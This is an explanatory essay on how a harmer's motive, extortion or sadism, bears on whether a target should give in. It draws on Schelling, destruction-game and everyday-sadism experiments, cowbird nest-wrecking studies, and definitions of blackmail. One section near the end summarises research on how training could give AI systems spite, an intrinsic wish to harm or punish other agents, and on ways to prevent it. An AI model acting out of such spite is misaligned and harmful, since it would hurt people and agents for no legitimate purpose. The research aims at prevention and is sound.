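# Extortion and sadism: how a harmer's motive bears on whether to give in

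## Two reasons for hurting someone

An extortionist hurts people, or threatens to, because he wants something from them. A sadist, in the nonclinical sense used here, hurts people because he wants them hurt. Both can make the same threat, and the person threatened has to decide whether to give in, often without knowing which of the two is making it. Game theorists, decision theorists, philosophers of law, and scholars of war and diplomacy have each studied part of this problem.

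The difference matters because a familiar argument for refusing threats depends on the harmer's motive. If threats never gain them anything, people who threaten for gain should stop making them. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates, and the economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that such a law need not seem cruel or odd when considered strategically. A pirate who sails for money has little reason to threaten a coast where nobody can pay him. The law gives no such reason to a raider who comes ashore because he likes burning villages, and it stops the villagers from offering him money to leave, which might have worked.

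### One threat, two harmers

Take a shopkeeper with a man standing at her counter. He asks for 30 and says that he will burn her stock tonight if she refuses. The fire would cost her 100. He is the harmer and she is the target. The 30 is his demand, and whatever she gives up to avoid the fire is her concession. His threat is the conditional statement that joins the fire to her refusal. (The units can be any money you like, and the 30 reaches him in full.)

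The analysis depends mostly on one more number, v, which is the harmer's net gain from doing the harm when it wins him no concession. If the man is an extortionist, v is negative (here −10), because setting the fire uses petrol and risks arrest. If he is a sadist, v is positive (here +20), because his enjoyment of the fire outweighs those drawbacks.

| What happens | Target | Extortionist | Sadist |
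|---|---|---|---|
| She refuses, no fire | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She refuses, fire | −100 | −10 | +20 |
| She pays, no fire | −30 | +30 | +30 |
| She pays, fire | −130 | +20 | +50 |

Once the shopkeeper has given her answer, only the harmer still has a choice. If she refused, the extortionist loses 10 by lighting the fire and nothing by going home, so he goes home. The sadist gains 20 by burning the stock, so he lights the fire. If she paid, the harmer keeps the money whatever he does next, so each man faces the same comparison as before. Without some further arrangement, the extortionist never burns the shop and the sadist always does, whether or not she pays the 30.

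Credibility is the target's reason to believe that the harm will follow if she refuses, and assurance is her reason to believe that it won't follow if she gives in. The sadist's threat is automatically credible, but he can give her no assurance. The extortionist gives her assurance but has little credibility, since she can trust him not to burn the shop after she pays and can trust him nearly as well not to burn it if she doesn't.

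Schelling called a statement a "threat" if the speaker would clearly prefer not to carry it out when the time came, and suggested "warning" if the speaker would have a reason to act anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, while telling him that you will shoot is a threat. By this usage, the extortionist threatens the shopkeeper and the sadist warns her. In ordinary English, both are threats, and this report follows the ordinary usage.

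States show the same difference. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling pointed out that nobody thought Churchill's promise to fight on the beaches came from a calculation. People expect a country to defend its own soil. Going to war with Germany over Poland was a matter of policy, and a state has to work to make threats of that kind credible.

### What each harmer has to add

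The extortionist can make his threat credible with a commitment, a step that binds him to a later act he would otherwise have no reason to perform. Schelling's model case is a man buying a house that is worth 20,000 dollars to him. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party under which he forfeits 5,000 if he pays more than 16,000 for the house. Paying more would now leave him worse off than not buying, so a seller who can see the bet must take 16,000 or lose the sale. The extortionist can similarly agree to pay an associate 15 if the shopkeeper refuses and her shop is still standing in the morning. He would then lose 15 by going home and only 10 by setting the fire, so he will set it, as he would with any penalty above 10.

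Such arrangements can fail. The house seller might pay the third party a little to release the buyer, and the shopkeeper might do the same with the associate. Schelling lists other devices, such as staking one's reputation or passing the decision to an agent who has different incentives. One of his examples is giving sadists the authority to inflict a punishment, which makes the threat of it believable. The extortionist could also pretend to want revenge so badly that he would accept a loss to get it, though Schelling suspected that this pretense comes most easily to people who really are vengeful.

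The game theorists R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had described plausible threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling rejected the comparison because the extortionist's own loss from the fire matters only while the shopkeeper is deciding whether to believe him. Once she believes the threat, she weighs 30 against 100, whether he would lose 10 or 500.

Once the shopkeeper has refused despite the commitment, the extortionist has nothing to gain from the fire, and both would be glad to see his arrangement with the associate called off. Schelling noticed this shared interest but doubted that the parties could always act on it, since each way of undoing a commitment leads to a different outcome. A sadist has no commitment to undo, and after a refusal only the shopkeeper wants to avoid the fire.

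The sadist still has a reason to burn the shop after he is paid, so he needs to make a promise. Schelling says that a deal requires one whenever it leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. He also treats the power to bind oneself as an asset. Companies, for example, benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because nobody would lend them money without it. If the sadist could deposit 25 with someone reliable and lose it if the shop burned, his promise would hold, because breaking it would cost him 25 and the fire is worth only 20 to him. He would end up with 30 instead of the 20 he would get from the fire alone, and she would lose 30 instead of 100. Without such a bond, his bad character loses him money too, because she can't trust him to spare the shop once she has paid.

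Schelling's example of a missing promise is a kidnapper who would like to let his prisoner go. Both men want the release, and both look for a way to ensure that the prisoner won't reveal who held him. Schelling's rather desperate suggestion is that the prisoner confess to an act that would expose him to blackmail, or commit one in front of his captor.

According to Schelling, every coercive threat needs an assurance that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. "One more step and I shoot" stops a man only if he also understands that he won't be shot if he stands still. If the gunman means to fire regardless, the man has no reason to obey. Schelling reports in a footnote that he sometimes tried to control his children by vaguely threatening to get angry, and that this stopped working once another child said, "Daddy's mad already."

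Standing still is also easy to reward, since each minute without a shot confirms the assurance that someone who stands still won't be shot. The demand for 30 relies on a harder kind of threat, which Schelling named compellence, that has to make someone do something. A harmer who says "move back a mile" has to persuade the other side that he won't then ask for a second mile, and Schelling adds that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble. The extortionist's good incentives therefore give his victim only limited assurance. Once the shopkeeper has paid, she can be fairly sure that he won't burn her shop tonight, but she has no such reason to think he won't be back next month with another demand.

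Scholars of international relations have recently complained that their field neglected this half of the subject. Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, treat credible assurance as one of coercion's two requirements. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, traces the neglect to the assumption that a harmer loses something by punishing, so he surely won't bother once he has got what he wanted. Pauly thinks this assumption is too hasty even for harmers who dislike punishing. It is at least sensible for the man with v at −10, but it is wrong for the man with v at +20, who gains from punishing.

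### When there is anything to bargain over

*The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of Schelling's *Arms and Influence*, gives the fullest statement of what coercion requires. Schelling begins by observing that inflicting suffering gains nothing directly. A man who burns a shop, for example, makes no money from the fire itself. Unless someone hurts for sport or revenge, his only purpose can be to influence what somebody does, and for that the victim has to see the harm coming and be able to avoid it by accommodation. Schelling says little more about sadists at this point, and the theory that follows is mostly about extortionists, so its conclusions may not apply to sadists.

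In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling says coercion requires that the parties' interests not be absolutely opposed. If the harmer enjoyed the victim's pain more than anything else, and the victim hated nothing more than seeing him satisfied, they would just go on hurting and frustrating each other. Coercion is possible when the harmer gets little or no satisfaction from the pain compared with what the victim can do for him, and when the victim would rather comply than suffer the pain.

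The sadist at the counter satisfies both inequalities, because he values the payment at 30 and the fire at 20, while the shopkeeper would lose 30 by paying and 100 in a fire. Any price between 20 and 100 leaves both of them better off than a fire does, if she can rely on him to keep his word. His minimum price is higher than that of an extortionist, who would settle for anything above zero.

Now raise v. At +100 the sadist gains from the fire exactly what she loses by it, and no price suits both of them, because every unit that makes one better off makes the other worse off by the same amount. Schelling calls this pure conflict and treats it as a special case, one that would arise in a war of complete extermination and hardly anywhere else. Being a sadist and being beyond bargaining are therefore separate matters. The sign of v settles whether the harmer wants the fire. Its size, set against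 what the target can offer, settles whether he would rather have something else. (Whether she ought to pay is a further calculation, and it turns on how likely he is to light the fire in each case.)

### Harm as a by-product

A third reason for harm fits neither man. Suppose a thief breaks up the shop to reach a cash box with 30 in it, and loses 10 in work and risk. His v is +20, the same as the sadist's, but he doesn't care about the damage itself. If the shopkeeper handed him the box, he would only lose 10 by breaking anything, so he would leave the shop alone. A positive v alone is therefore weak evidence of sadism. One also has to ask whether the harmer would still do the damage if he already had everything else he came for.

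*The Diplomacy of Violence* distinguishes brute force, which takes what you want, from the power to hurt, which makes someone give it to you. Brute force has to overcome the other side's strength but can ignore its wishes, so it also works against weeds and floods. The power to hurt works as pressure only on a victim who can feel pain or has something to lose. Brute force succeeds when it is used, but the power to hurt works best when held in reserve. If an extortionist has to set the fire he threatened, his plan has failed.

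Schelling uses several examples to show that brute force and coercion can look the same from the outside. Hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the dead might have looked much the same either way. Verdun was a contest of strength if the Germans wanted to get rid of French infantry as a military obstacle, but it was coercion if they wanted to make the loss of sons and husbands so unbearable that surrender would come as a relief. Prisons can also serve either purpose. If a state locks up thieves to keep them off the streets, having many prisoners is a sign of success, but if it wants to frighten people out of stealing, success means having few people to lock up.

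The same bombing can be coercion to one group and brute force to another. The air raids of 1940 were pure pain to Londoners, meant to scare them. *The Diplomacy of Violence* observes that for Churchill's government they were a source of inefficiency that made people late for work, and that a few casualties were not going to coerce it. Preparations for brute force can also pass for bargaining. Pauly gives the example of Japan, which kept its diplomats negotiating with the United States in 1941 after it had decided on war.

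People who harm others seldom have a single motive. Force tends to be thoughtless, vengeful or obstinate, and Schelling warns that "the motives themselves can be mixed and confused." Because v is a net figure, it handles mixed motives better than the labels "extortionist" and "sadist" do. A man who would get 5 worth of pleasure from the fire and run 15 worth of risk has a v of −10, so he will behave just as the extortionist does, even though his motives are mixed.

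A harmer's motive can change during a conflict, and a victim's refusal to give in can help turn an extortionist into a sadist. *The Diplomacy of Violence* recalls the slaughter when the Crusaders took Jerusalem in 1099, and similar scenes when Tyre fell to Alexander after a siege. Soldiers who might have wanted only the city at the start had suffered outside its walls for a long time, and by the end they wanted to kill the people inside.

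Schelling quotes a speech that depends on this distinction. In Shakespeare's *Henry V*, the king tells the men of Harfleur to surrender while he still controls his soldiers, because once the assault begins he will be unable to stop them from murdering and raping. Henry wants the town and gains nothing from these horrors, but his soldiers would commit them without being asked. Their appetite for violence makes his threat believable, and he can keep his offer of mercy only as long as they obey him.

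## Harm wanted for its own sake

We can't tell from a positive v what a harmer gets out of the harm. Five men could each want to burn the shopkeeper's stock for a different reason.

| Motive | What he values | What would leave him no reason for the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Sadism | Her suffering | Learning that the fire wouldn't upset her |
| Spite | Her loss compared with his own position | Getting ahead of her some other way |
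| Revenge | Paying her back for a wrong | Learning that she never wronged him |
| Punishment | Her future obedience, or other people's | Learning that the fire won't change anyone's behavior |
| Rivalry | Something scarce, such as her customers | Getting the customers without a fire |

People use these terms more loosely in ordinary speech and in much of the research, where "spite" often includes sadism and sometimes revenge. Revenge and punishment are easy to confuse because both usually follow a wrong. Suppose a dismissed employee secretly burns his former employer's stock the night before he emigrates for good. He may have had his revenge, but he hasn't punished her in the sense used here, since nobody will behave differently for fear of him.

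### A negative weight on someone's welfare

Economists write such motives into a utility function, a formula that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. A simple one for the man at the counter is

U = x + a·y

where x is his own money, y is the shopkeeper's welfare, and a is the weight he puts on her welfare. A purely selfish man has an a of zero, and a kind man has a positive a. The fire costs him 10 and costs her 100, so

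v = −10 − 100a

When a is zero, v is −10 and he is the extortionist. When a is −0.3, her loss is worth 30 to him, so v is +20 and he is the sadist. The switch comes at a = −0.1 because he would lose a tenth as much from the fire as she would. When a harmer loses little by doing harm, a little ill will is enough to produce it, and if he lost nothing from the fire, any negative a would be enough.

Paying also lowers the shopkeeper's welfare, so under the formula a man who resented her welfare in every form would value a payment of 30 at 39, and a payment of about 15 would please him as much as the fire. The sadist in the earlier table gets no extra value from a payment, because he enjoys the fire and doesn't care whether she is short of money.

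For the spiteful man, the thing to weigh is the gap between them:

U = x + k(x − y)

The fire costs him 10 and her 100, so he gains 90 relative to her, and v is positive once k exceeds one ninth. That is so close to the sadist's threshold that we could hardly tell the two men apart from a single fire. Knowing who is richer helps to distinguish them. If the spiteful man is merely envious, meaning that the gap bothers him only when he is behind, he has no reason to burn down a poorer shopkeeper's shop.

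*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destructive behavior, proposes a longer formula. It includes the agent's own money, his feelings about how money is divided, his pleasure in the act of destroying, his pleasure in the amount of damage, and his response to harm that the other person has done or seems about to do. Separating the act from the damage distinguishes an arsonist who likes fires from a sadist who likes what fires do to people. The response to expected harm matters because a frightened person who strikes first can look malicious.

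Experimenters can test whether someone wants harm for its own sake by seeing whether he will pay to hurt a person anonymously, when that person hasn't provoked him and the harm can't influence anyone. Requiring payment rules out hurting someone idly. The lack of provocation rules out revenge, and anonymity prevents him from using the harm to make others obey him. The experimenter should also choose a target who can't strike back and isn't richer, because fear or envy could otherwise produce the same act. Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and the results depend heavily on which ones they meet.

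### Burning other people's money

Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, gave 116 people, mostly students, a chance to destroy each other's winnings. Groups of four sat behind screens and placed bets for ten rounds. Everyone knew that the two players whose surnames came first in the alphabet received 130 tokens a round, while the others received 100, and that these two later got a gift of another 500. After the betting and the gift, the favored players had about 11 pounds each and the others about 6. Each player could then pay to "eliminate" other players' money, which went to nobody. The price ranged from 2 to 25 pence per pound eliminated, depending on the session.

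A selfish player would have burned none of the others' money, but 62.5 percent of the players burned some, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of their earnings. Zizzo and Oswald had expected the price of 25 pence to deter most people. It reduced the average amount burned from about 940 tokens at the lower prices to about 525, but the price had no detectable effect on whether people burned at all.

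The players paid to harm strangers by burning their money, but their choice of victims suggests envy or a sense of injustice more than sadism. They targeted the rich more than the poor, and disadvantaged players targeted money from undeserved gifts more than money from betting. Some of the favored players had another reason. One who wrote afterward, "So I fried them first," had expected the others to burn everything.

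Another weakness of the rules was that the experimenters raised any negative balance to zero, so a player who expected to go bankrupt could burn other people's money for free. Zizzo and Oswald checked whether this had distorted the results and found that burners and nonburners went bankrupt at about the same rate (26 percent and 28 percent, respectively).

A follow-up, *Fear the evil eye*, addressed the fear of other players more directly. Everyone made a decision, but only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect, so a player whose decision to burn took effect had nothing to fear from the others. Almost half of the participants still burned money. But three in four still followed the pattern of burning richer players' money at least as much as poorer players', so envy remains a good explanation.

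In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, Abbink and Sadrieh (2008) tried to remove envy as a motive with a "joy-of-destruction game". They put 40 students at Tilburg University into anonymous pairs that stayed together for eight or ten rounds. In each round the students earned money by evaluating magazine advertisements. Chance decided how many advertisements each student got, so both partners could expect to earn the same. Each then decided how much of the other's money to destroy, up to 80 cents. In the "open" version the victim could see what the partner had done. In the "hidden" version the experimenters also destroyed a random amount, between nothing and 1.60 euros, so the victim usually couldn't tell how much of the loss the partner had caused.

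The students destroyed money in 8.5 percent of decisions in the open version and in 39.4 percent in the hidden one. Students who had earned little in a round were no more destructive than the rest, which counts against envy as the motive. In the hidden version they also didn't respond noticeably to how much they had just lost, which counts against revenge. In both versions destruction rose sharply in the last round, when the partner could no longer retaliate.

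That is good evidence that fear of retaliation holds some people back. It's weaker evidence of sadism, because destruction was free. By the formula above, anyone with the slightest ill will would destroy something, and a bored student with no ill will might too. Abbink and Sadrieh also acknowledge that some students may have been retaliating in advance for harm they expected.

### What remains when nobody has anything to fear

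Abbink and Herrmann later ran the hidden game for a single round, so victims could not retaliate, and made destruction cost a fifth of the damage it did. Jeon and Mago report that 25.8 percent of the players destroyed money, and that a little over half of those players expected their partners to do the same. The rest, about 11 percent of all players, paid to hurt someone they did not expect to harm them.

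Abbink and de Haan let players pay to wipe out a partner's earnings and leave the partner unable to retaliate. The destruction rate reached 77.8 percent when both players had this power and was zero when only one did. Simunovic and colleagues found a similar drop, from about half of the players to 4 percent. But Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 percent of players used a one-sided power to destroy, and Chowdhury and colleagues found a rate of about 11 percent in an online game with more than 400 Americans.

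Between 0 and about 15 percent of people still do damage when they have nothing to fear. The 11 percent in the American study comes from a game in which destruction was free, so it doesn't show that these people would have paid to destroy. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas et al.) combined 95 studies with 24,086 participants and, according to Jeon and Mago, found that people destroy about 30 percent of the time when they can. That average is less useful here because it mixes malice with fear, envy and anger at unfair treatment. Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, reviewed 46 studies and named two main motives, pure spite and a wish to reduce inequality.

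Circumstances also change the results more than one would expect if people had a fixed dislike of others. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer et al. studied more than 10,000 people who could pay to destroy someone else's money. The rate of destruction rose from roughly 4 percent to 13 percent when people decided in groups and nobody could trace the choice to one member. Müller and colleagues reduced destruction by giving participants something else to do, which suggests that some of it comes from boredom. In a study by Blackwell and Diamond, 22 percent of participants destroyed money when there was no hugging, but none did when they hugged before the game. Hugging after the first round reduced the rate only from 23 percent to 11 percent.

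Scarcity also seems to matter. Prediger and colleagues compared herders from two parts of southern Namibia with similar cultures but different grazing. Where grazing was poorer, 40 percent paid to reduce another person's income, against 23.3 percent where it was richer. Even among herders who didn't expect to be attacked, the rates were 22 and 7 percent. The herders weren't strictly rivals in the game, since they played for money and not for scarce grazing, but years of rivalry over grazing may have made those in the poorer area readier to harm people. About one in six of those who paid to reduce another person's income had also made above-median contributions to a common fund, which is hard to reconcile with a general dislike of other people's welfare.

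### Bugs and white noise

Economists mostly count destructive acts and then try to work out the motive, whereas Buckels, Jones and Paulhus first asked people whether they enjoyed cruelty and then watched what they did. They were studying "everyday sadism", the enjoyment of cruelty in people who aren't criminals or patients. They wanted to know whether it predicts cruel behavior better than the "Dark Triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, three traits psychologists already used to explain why some people exploit others.

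In one experiment from *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism* (Buckels, Jones and Paulhus, 2013), a final sample of 71 psychology students chose among killing bugs, helping to kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets and putting up with ice water. Those who chose killing had to drop live pill bugs named Muffin, Ike and Tootsie into a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound. A hidden barrier kept the bugs from being harmed. About 27 percent of the students chose to kill bugs, and the same share chose to help kill them.

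Students with higher sadism scores leaned toward killing, with each standard deviation roughly doubling the odds of the crueler choice after adjustments for the Dark Triad, gender and fear of bugs. Without the adjustments for gender and fear, the result was not statistically significant. The choice also isn't quite the test described above, since anyone who picked the bugs avoided the toilets and the ice water. The students' reports afterward are more telling. Among those with high sadism scores, students who killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who didn't, while killing made no such difference to students with low scores.

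The other experiment came closer to the test. Students played a reaction-time game against a fictitious opponent, and after each win they could blast the opponent with white noise. The opponent always chose a blast level of zero, so there was nothing to avenge. Some students could deliver the blast immediately, while others first had to count letters in nonsense text. Among those who could blast immediately, sadism and psychopathy each predicted louder and longer blasts. Students with high sadism scores also tended to turn the noise up once they saw that the opponent wouldn't attack. Someone acting out of fear or revenge would have less reason to continue against a harmless opponent, so this pattern fits sadism better.

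The data from Buckels and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that only sadists were willing to work for the chance to hurt an innocent person. Students with higher sadism scores tended to do the boring task more often (a correlation of 0.40). But the condition had only 39 students, and after controlling for the Dark Triad and gender, the association had a p-value of .08, above the usual threshold of .05. The game was also a contest, so a student might have hoped that a loud blast would make the opponent play worse.

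A later study used the bug grinder again, along with a noise task whose victim was an actor in a recorded video, according to PsyPost's *New psychology study shows how a dark trait predicts a disturbing kind*. A summary by Ethical Psychology (2025) reports that psychopathy was the Dark Triad trait most strongly linked to pleasure in hurting others, and that its "coldheartedness" component had a unique link to enjoying the bug killing. That makes it harder to treat psychopaths as people who harm only when it's useful to them, which is roughly how Buckels and colleagues had described them. Sadism scores do predict other things, such as the enjoyment of cruel games and videos measured in *Behavioral Evidence of Everyday Sadism* (Córdova et al., 2018), but someone can enjoy a cruel video without being willing to give something up for the chance to hurt a person.

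### Birds that wreck nests

Brown-headed cowbirds, like the thief with the cash box, may benefit directly from the harm they do. They lay their eggs in other birds' nests and leave the owners to raise the chicks. Most host species put up with this even when the cowbird's egg looks nothing like their own. One proposed explanation is that cowbirds behave like a mafia, returning to check on their eggs and wrecking the nests of hosts that have thrown the eggs out. Another possibility is "farming", in which a cowbird wrecks a nest that doesn't contain its egg so that the owners will build another, where it can lay at the right time.

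In *Retaliatory mafia behavior by a parasitic cowbird favors host acceptance*, Hoover and Robinson (2007) distinguished between these explanations by studying 182 nests of the prothonotary warbler, a small songbird, in the swamps of southern Illinois. They mounted nest boxes on greased poles to keep other predators away and controlled whether cowbirds could get in. Since these warblers don't eject cowbird eggs, the researchers did it themselves.

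| What happened to the cowbird egg | Could cowbirds get in? | Nests | Wrecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers removed it | Yes | 46 | 56% |
| There never was one | Yes | 72 | 20% |
| Researchers left it | Yes | 32 | 6% |
| Researchers removed it | Not after incubation began | 16 | 0% |
| There never was one | Never | 16 | 0% |

Nobody saw the cowbirds wreck nests, but the nests they couldn't enter all survived, including those from which researchers had removed a cowbird egg. That makes it unlikely that the warblers were abandoning disturbed nests or that some other predator was responsible. If cowbirds only farmed, they should have wrecked nests that had lost a cowbird egg and nests that never had one at similar rates. If they only retaliated, nests that never had a cowbird egg should have been as safe as those that kept one. The actual rates were 56 percent for nests whose cowbird egg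 was removed, 20 percent for nests that never had one, and 6 percent for nests that kept one, which suggests that the birds do both.

Farming is self-interested harm, so it is no evidence that cowbirds are sadists. A cowbird can give no weight to a warbler's welfare and still have a positive v, because wrecking the nest leads to a new one where it can lay. Warblers that lost a nest this way built another, and cowbirds laid in 85 percent of the new nests the researchers could track, compared with 36 percent of other nests in the area at the time.

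Retaliation also gives the cowbird another chance to lay, so it isn't quite extortion as defined here, and the threat is credible without any commitment. The warbler also has an assurance that the cowbird will spare its nest if it complies, since a cowbird that wrecked the nest would lose its own egg. The warbler does better by complying. When cowbirds were free to return, nests from which researchers had removed the cowbird egg produced 60 percent fewer warbler offspring than nests where the researchers had left it.

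Cowbirds might farm nests they have laid in more often simply because they already know where those nests are. If so, the difference between 56 and 20 percent would partly reflect better information. Hoover and Robinson see no logical alternative to retaliation, but the experiment would be more convincing on this point if cowbirds had been equally familiar with both groups of nests.

The pattern may also be local. *Twenty-two years of brood parasitism data do not support the mafia hypothesis* (Turner, Hauber and Reichard, 2022) examines records of dark-eyed juncos in Virginia, where researchers had removed cowbird eggs from 116 nests and left them in 46. The juncos did better when the egg was removed, the opposite of what retaliation predicts. Only 5 of the 46 nests that kept a cowbird egg fledged any juncos, so juncos had little to gain by keeping the egg, even under threat of retaliation.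 This wasn't a planned experiment, and the records lack some of the comparisons that Hoover and Robinson could make.

A cowbird's retaliation can make the host comply only if the host's response depends on what has happened to it. *Plastic behaviors in hosts promote the emergence of retaliatory parasites* supports this with an evolutionary model of the same contest. Hosts in the model respond according to their earlier encounters with the parasite, and this learning is crucial for retaliation to evolve. Even then, retaliation comes and goes without settling at a stable level.

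### How a taste for harm could arise

Selection can favor nest wrecking whether or not the birds want warblers to suffer. A process that rewards harmful behavior may produce an agent that harms others when doing so benefits it, or one that wants the harm for its own sake. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton examine how training might produce AI systems of the second kind. They define spite broadly, as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate other agents' preferences under at least some conditions. This includes a general wish to harm, vengefulness and hatred of a particular group, but not punishment carried out for its effects.

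An agent could come to want harm for its own sake through selection on relative success. Suppose a training process keeps whichever of two agents scores higher. An agent can earn 3 points, or it can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 10. Giving up the point lowers its own score but puts it 9 points ahead of the rival instead of 3, so it does better in the contest. After enough contests like this, the agent may come to value the rival's loss directly, even when there is no contest. This pressure should be weaker when there are many competitors, because hurting one rival also helps all the others.

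An AI system might also pick up spite by imitating humans who retaliate when they have nothing to gain. Spite can also be useful because it makes an agent's threats more believable, and a preference that was useful in training can spread to cases where it isn't. Macé and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with human revenge. Deterrence probably explains vengeful feelings, but a review they cite found that people taking revenge don't seem to be thinking about deterrence and sometimes act in ways that wouldn't deter anyone.

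A toy example shows how training could miss a desire to harm for its own sake. In it, agents cooperate because each will punish any betrayal forever. As long as everyone cooperates, nobody carries out the punishment, so training never penalizes its harshness. An agent could then finish training with a desire to punish endlessly that it has never acted on.

Macé and colleagues think that few people unconditionally want to do others great harm, but that vengefulness is everywhere and hostility toward outsiders is common. The destruction experiments mostly fit this. Chowdhury and colleagues found that Americans destroyed more of a stranger's income once they knew the stranger's politics, and Chuah and colleagues found that Indonesians who had lived through the conflict in Aceh were more destructive, especially toward the other ethnic group. Arbitrary group labels made no significant difference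 in the study by Simunovic and colleagues, so group membership seems to increase destruction only when people already care about the group.

Macé and colleagues suggest scoring AI systems on their own results instead of on whether they beat others, and removing spiteful behavior from their training data. Their case is theoretical, and they aren't confident that such measures would work, partly because it's hard to predict how tendencies formed early in training affect a system's eventual goals. They also want AI systems to be able to punish uncooperative behavior, so developers couldn't just penalize every harmful act and would need a way to tell whether a system punished someone as a deterrent or because it wanted the harm itself.

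## Telling a threat from an offer

Suppose a landslide is heading for the shopkeeper's stock, which is worth 100. A man with a digger can divert the mud, and he asks for 30 to do it. If she refuses, she loses the stock and he spends the evening on another job worth 20 to him. If she pays and he does the work, she loses 30 and he gains 30. If she pays and he goes to the other job anyway, she loses 130 and he gains 50. If he did the work for nothing, neither would gain or lose anything.

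Those are exactly the sadist's payoffs. Most people would still call one man a contractor and the other a criminal, because the payoffs leave out what would have happened if the man had never turned up. The shopkeeper would have lost her stock without the contractor, but she would have kept it if the sadist had stayed away. The outcome people compare a proposal with is called its baseline. Paying 30 is a loss compared with having an intact shop, but it saves her 70 compared with having a buried one.

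The landslide example comes from Vladimir Nesov, who asked in the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *Duller blackmail definitions* (2013) what separates a landslide from an opponent who has decided to do damage. The answer is less obvious than it looks. If the shopkeeper ignores the world in which the man never came, she will treat the extortionist and the contractor alike. She doesn't want to, because she wants contractors to keep coming and extortionists to hear that she never pays. Still, it seems odd to let an outcome she can't have decide how she treats the outcomes she can have. By the time she hears the demand, the man is at her counter, and a world without him is no more available to her than one in which a stranger gives her 1,000.

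Nesov had earlier suggested that "blackmail", used here for any kind of extortion, is just a feeling that one shouldn't cooperate. Another commenter, wedrifid, compared it to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. He argued that people call a proposal extortion when they have decided to reject the split. This may accurately describe how people think, but it would make "never give in to extortion" useless as advice, because the shopkeeper would learn only that she should refuse what she had already decided to refuse.

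### Letters and sandals

Armstrong's post tries out a definition that uses no baseline. It applies when a harmer commits to doing X unless the target does Y. X must be against his own interest, he must be unwilling to do it if he knew that she would never do Y, and she must prefer that he hadn't made the commitment. Armstrong's model case is a pair of former lovers, one of whom threatens to publish their letters unless the other pays. The case fits because publication would hurt them both.

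Unfortunately, this definition also counts a seller with a fixed price as an extortionist. Suppose a man owns something worth £9 to him and £1,000 to his customer, and he commits to rejecting any offer of £10 or less. Turning down £9.50 is against his interest, and he wouldn't do it if he knew that she would never offer more than £10. She would rather he hadn't made the commitment.

Armstrong also turned the problem into a story about a Baron and a Countess. The Baron gives an assistant his and the Countess's love letters, with orders to publish them unless she hands over a valuable vase. A servant breaks the vase, and the assistant publishes the letters. Then the Countess acquires one of the god Hermes's winged sandals, which is nearly worthless without the other. The Baron has no use for the other sandal, but he remembers seeing it in a shop and hurries to buy it to sell to her for more.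 In later twists, he already owns the sandal and cancels a plan to give it to charity, or he hires a god to make a new one, which keeps the god too busy to make one for her. He finally swears to accept no less than 20 pieces of silver, having spent the equivalent of 19.98.

Each of these steps makes sense only if the Baron expects the Countess to pay, and she would prefer that he had stayed at home, so all of them are extortion under the definition. Richard Kennaway, who argued with Armstrong in the comments, would call only the case of the letters extortion. For the sandal he suggested "engrossing, forestalling, regrating", old offenses that involved buying up goods to resell at a higher price, and he noted that they are no longer illegal in England.

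Oscar Cunningham's comment on the same post explains that the cases look so alike because both are disputes about how to divide a gain. When something worth £9 to the seller and £1,000 to the buyer changes hands, they have £991 to share. When the extortionist at the counter leaves the shop alone, the shopkeeper saves 100 and he saves 10, so they have 110 to share. If she pays him 30, he gains 40 and she gains 70.

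Cunningham thinks this seems like extortion because the 110 has an obvious division, in which the man goes home and each of them keeps what the fire would have taken from them. Game theorists call this a Schelling point, an outcome people can settle on without discussion because each expects the other to choose it. A target who always insists on her obvious share will refuse the extortionist but still buy things in shops.

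This works less well against the sadist. The fire is worth 20 to him, so avoiding it makes the two of them only 80 better off in total. If he gets neither the fire nor any payment, he is 20 worse off than he would have been with the fire, so he has no reason to accept that division, even though it may seem obvious to her.

### A tree with a default

In *extortion and trade negotiations*, Armstrong reintroduces the baseline, which he calls the default, and draws the situation as a tree. The harmer moves first and either lets the default happen or makes a threat. If he makes a threat, the target either surrenders or resists. If she resists, he either carries out the threat or drops it.

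Armstrong then adds that surrender must be the harmer's best outcome, since otherwise he would have no reason to threaten, and must be worse for the target than the default. Carrying out the threat must also be worse for the harmer than either dropping it or the default. The threat is extortion because carrying it out would leave the target worse off than the default.

The extortionist at the counter meets all of these conditions if the default is that he says nothing and the shop is left standing. A merchant who holds out for his price also makes threats in Armstrong's sense, since bargaining consists largely of threats to walk away. But if he walks away, his customer is back at the default and no worse off.

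The sadist isn't an extortionist by this definition, because he would rather burn the shop than leave it alone. If the default is what he would have done without asking for money, then the default is a burned shop, and paying him is better than that, just as paying the contractor is better than a landslide.

The tree sorts cases well when everyone agrees on the default, but often they don't. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans' default was that Cuba had no nuclear missiles. The Soviets' default was that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Armstrong suggests that once the blockade was in place and Soviet ships were on their way, the default seemed to be nuclear war, and hardly anything could count as extortion compared with that. In a dispute over a pay cut, the union will treat the company's history of decent pay as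 the default, while the managers will point to its history of making a profit.

Negotiators also try to move the default. One may say that he is happy with the terms but can't answer for his president, who is crazy, much as Henry V said he couldn't answer for his soldiers at Harfleur. In other cases it's unclear what the default is. If one person has water, another has food, and both will die unless they trade, then death is the result of failing to agree. But neither would ever choose that result, and it's hard to say whether an outcome that will never happen can serve as the default.

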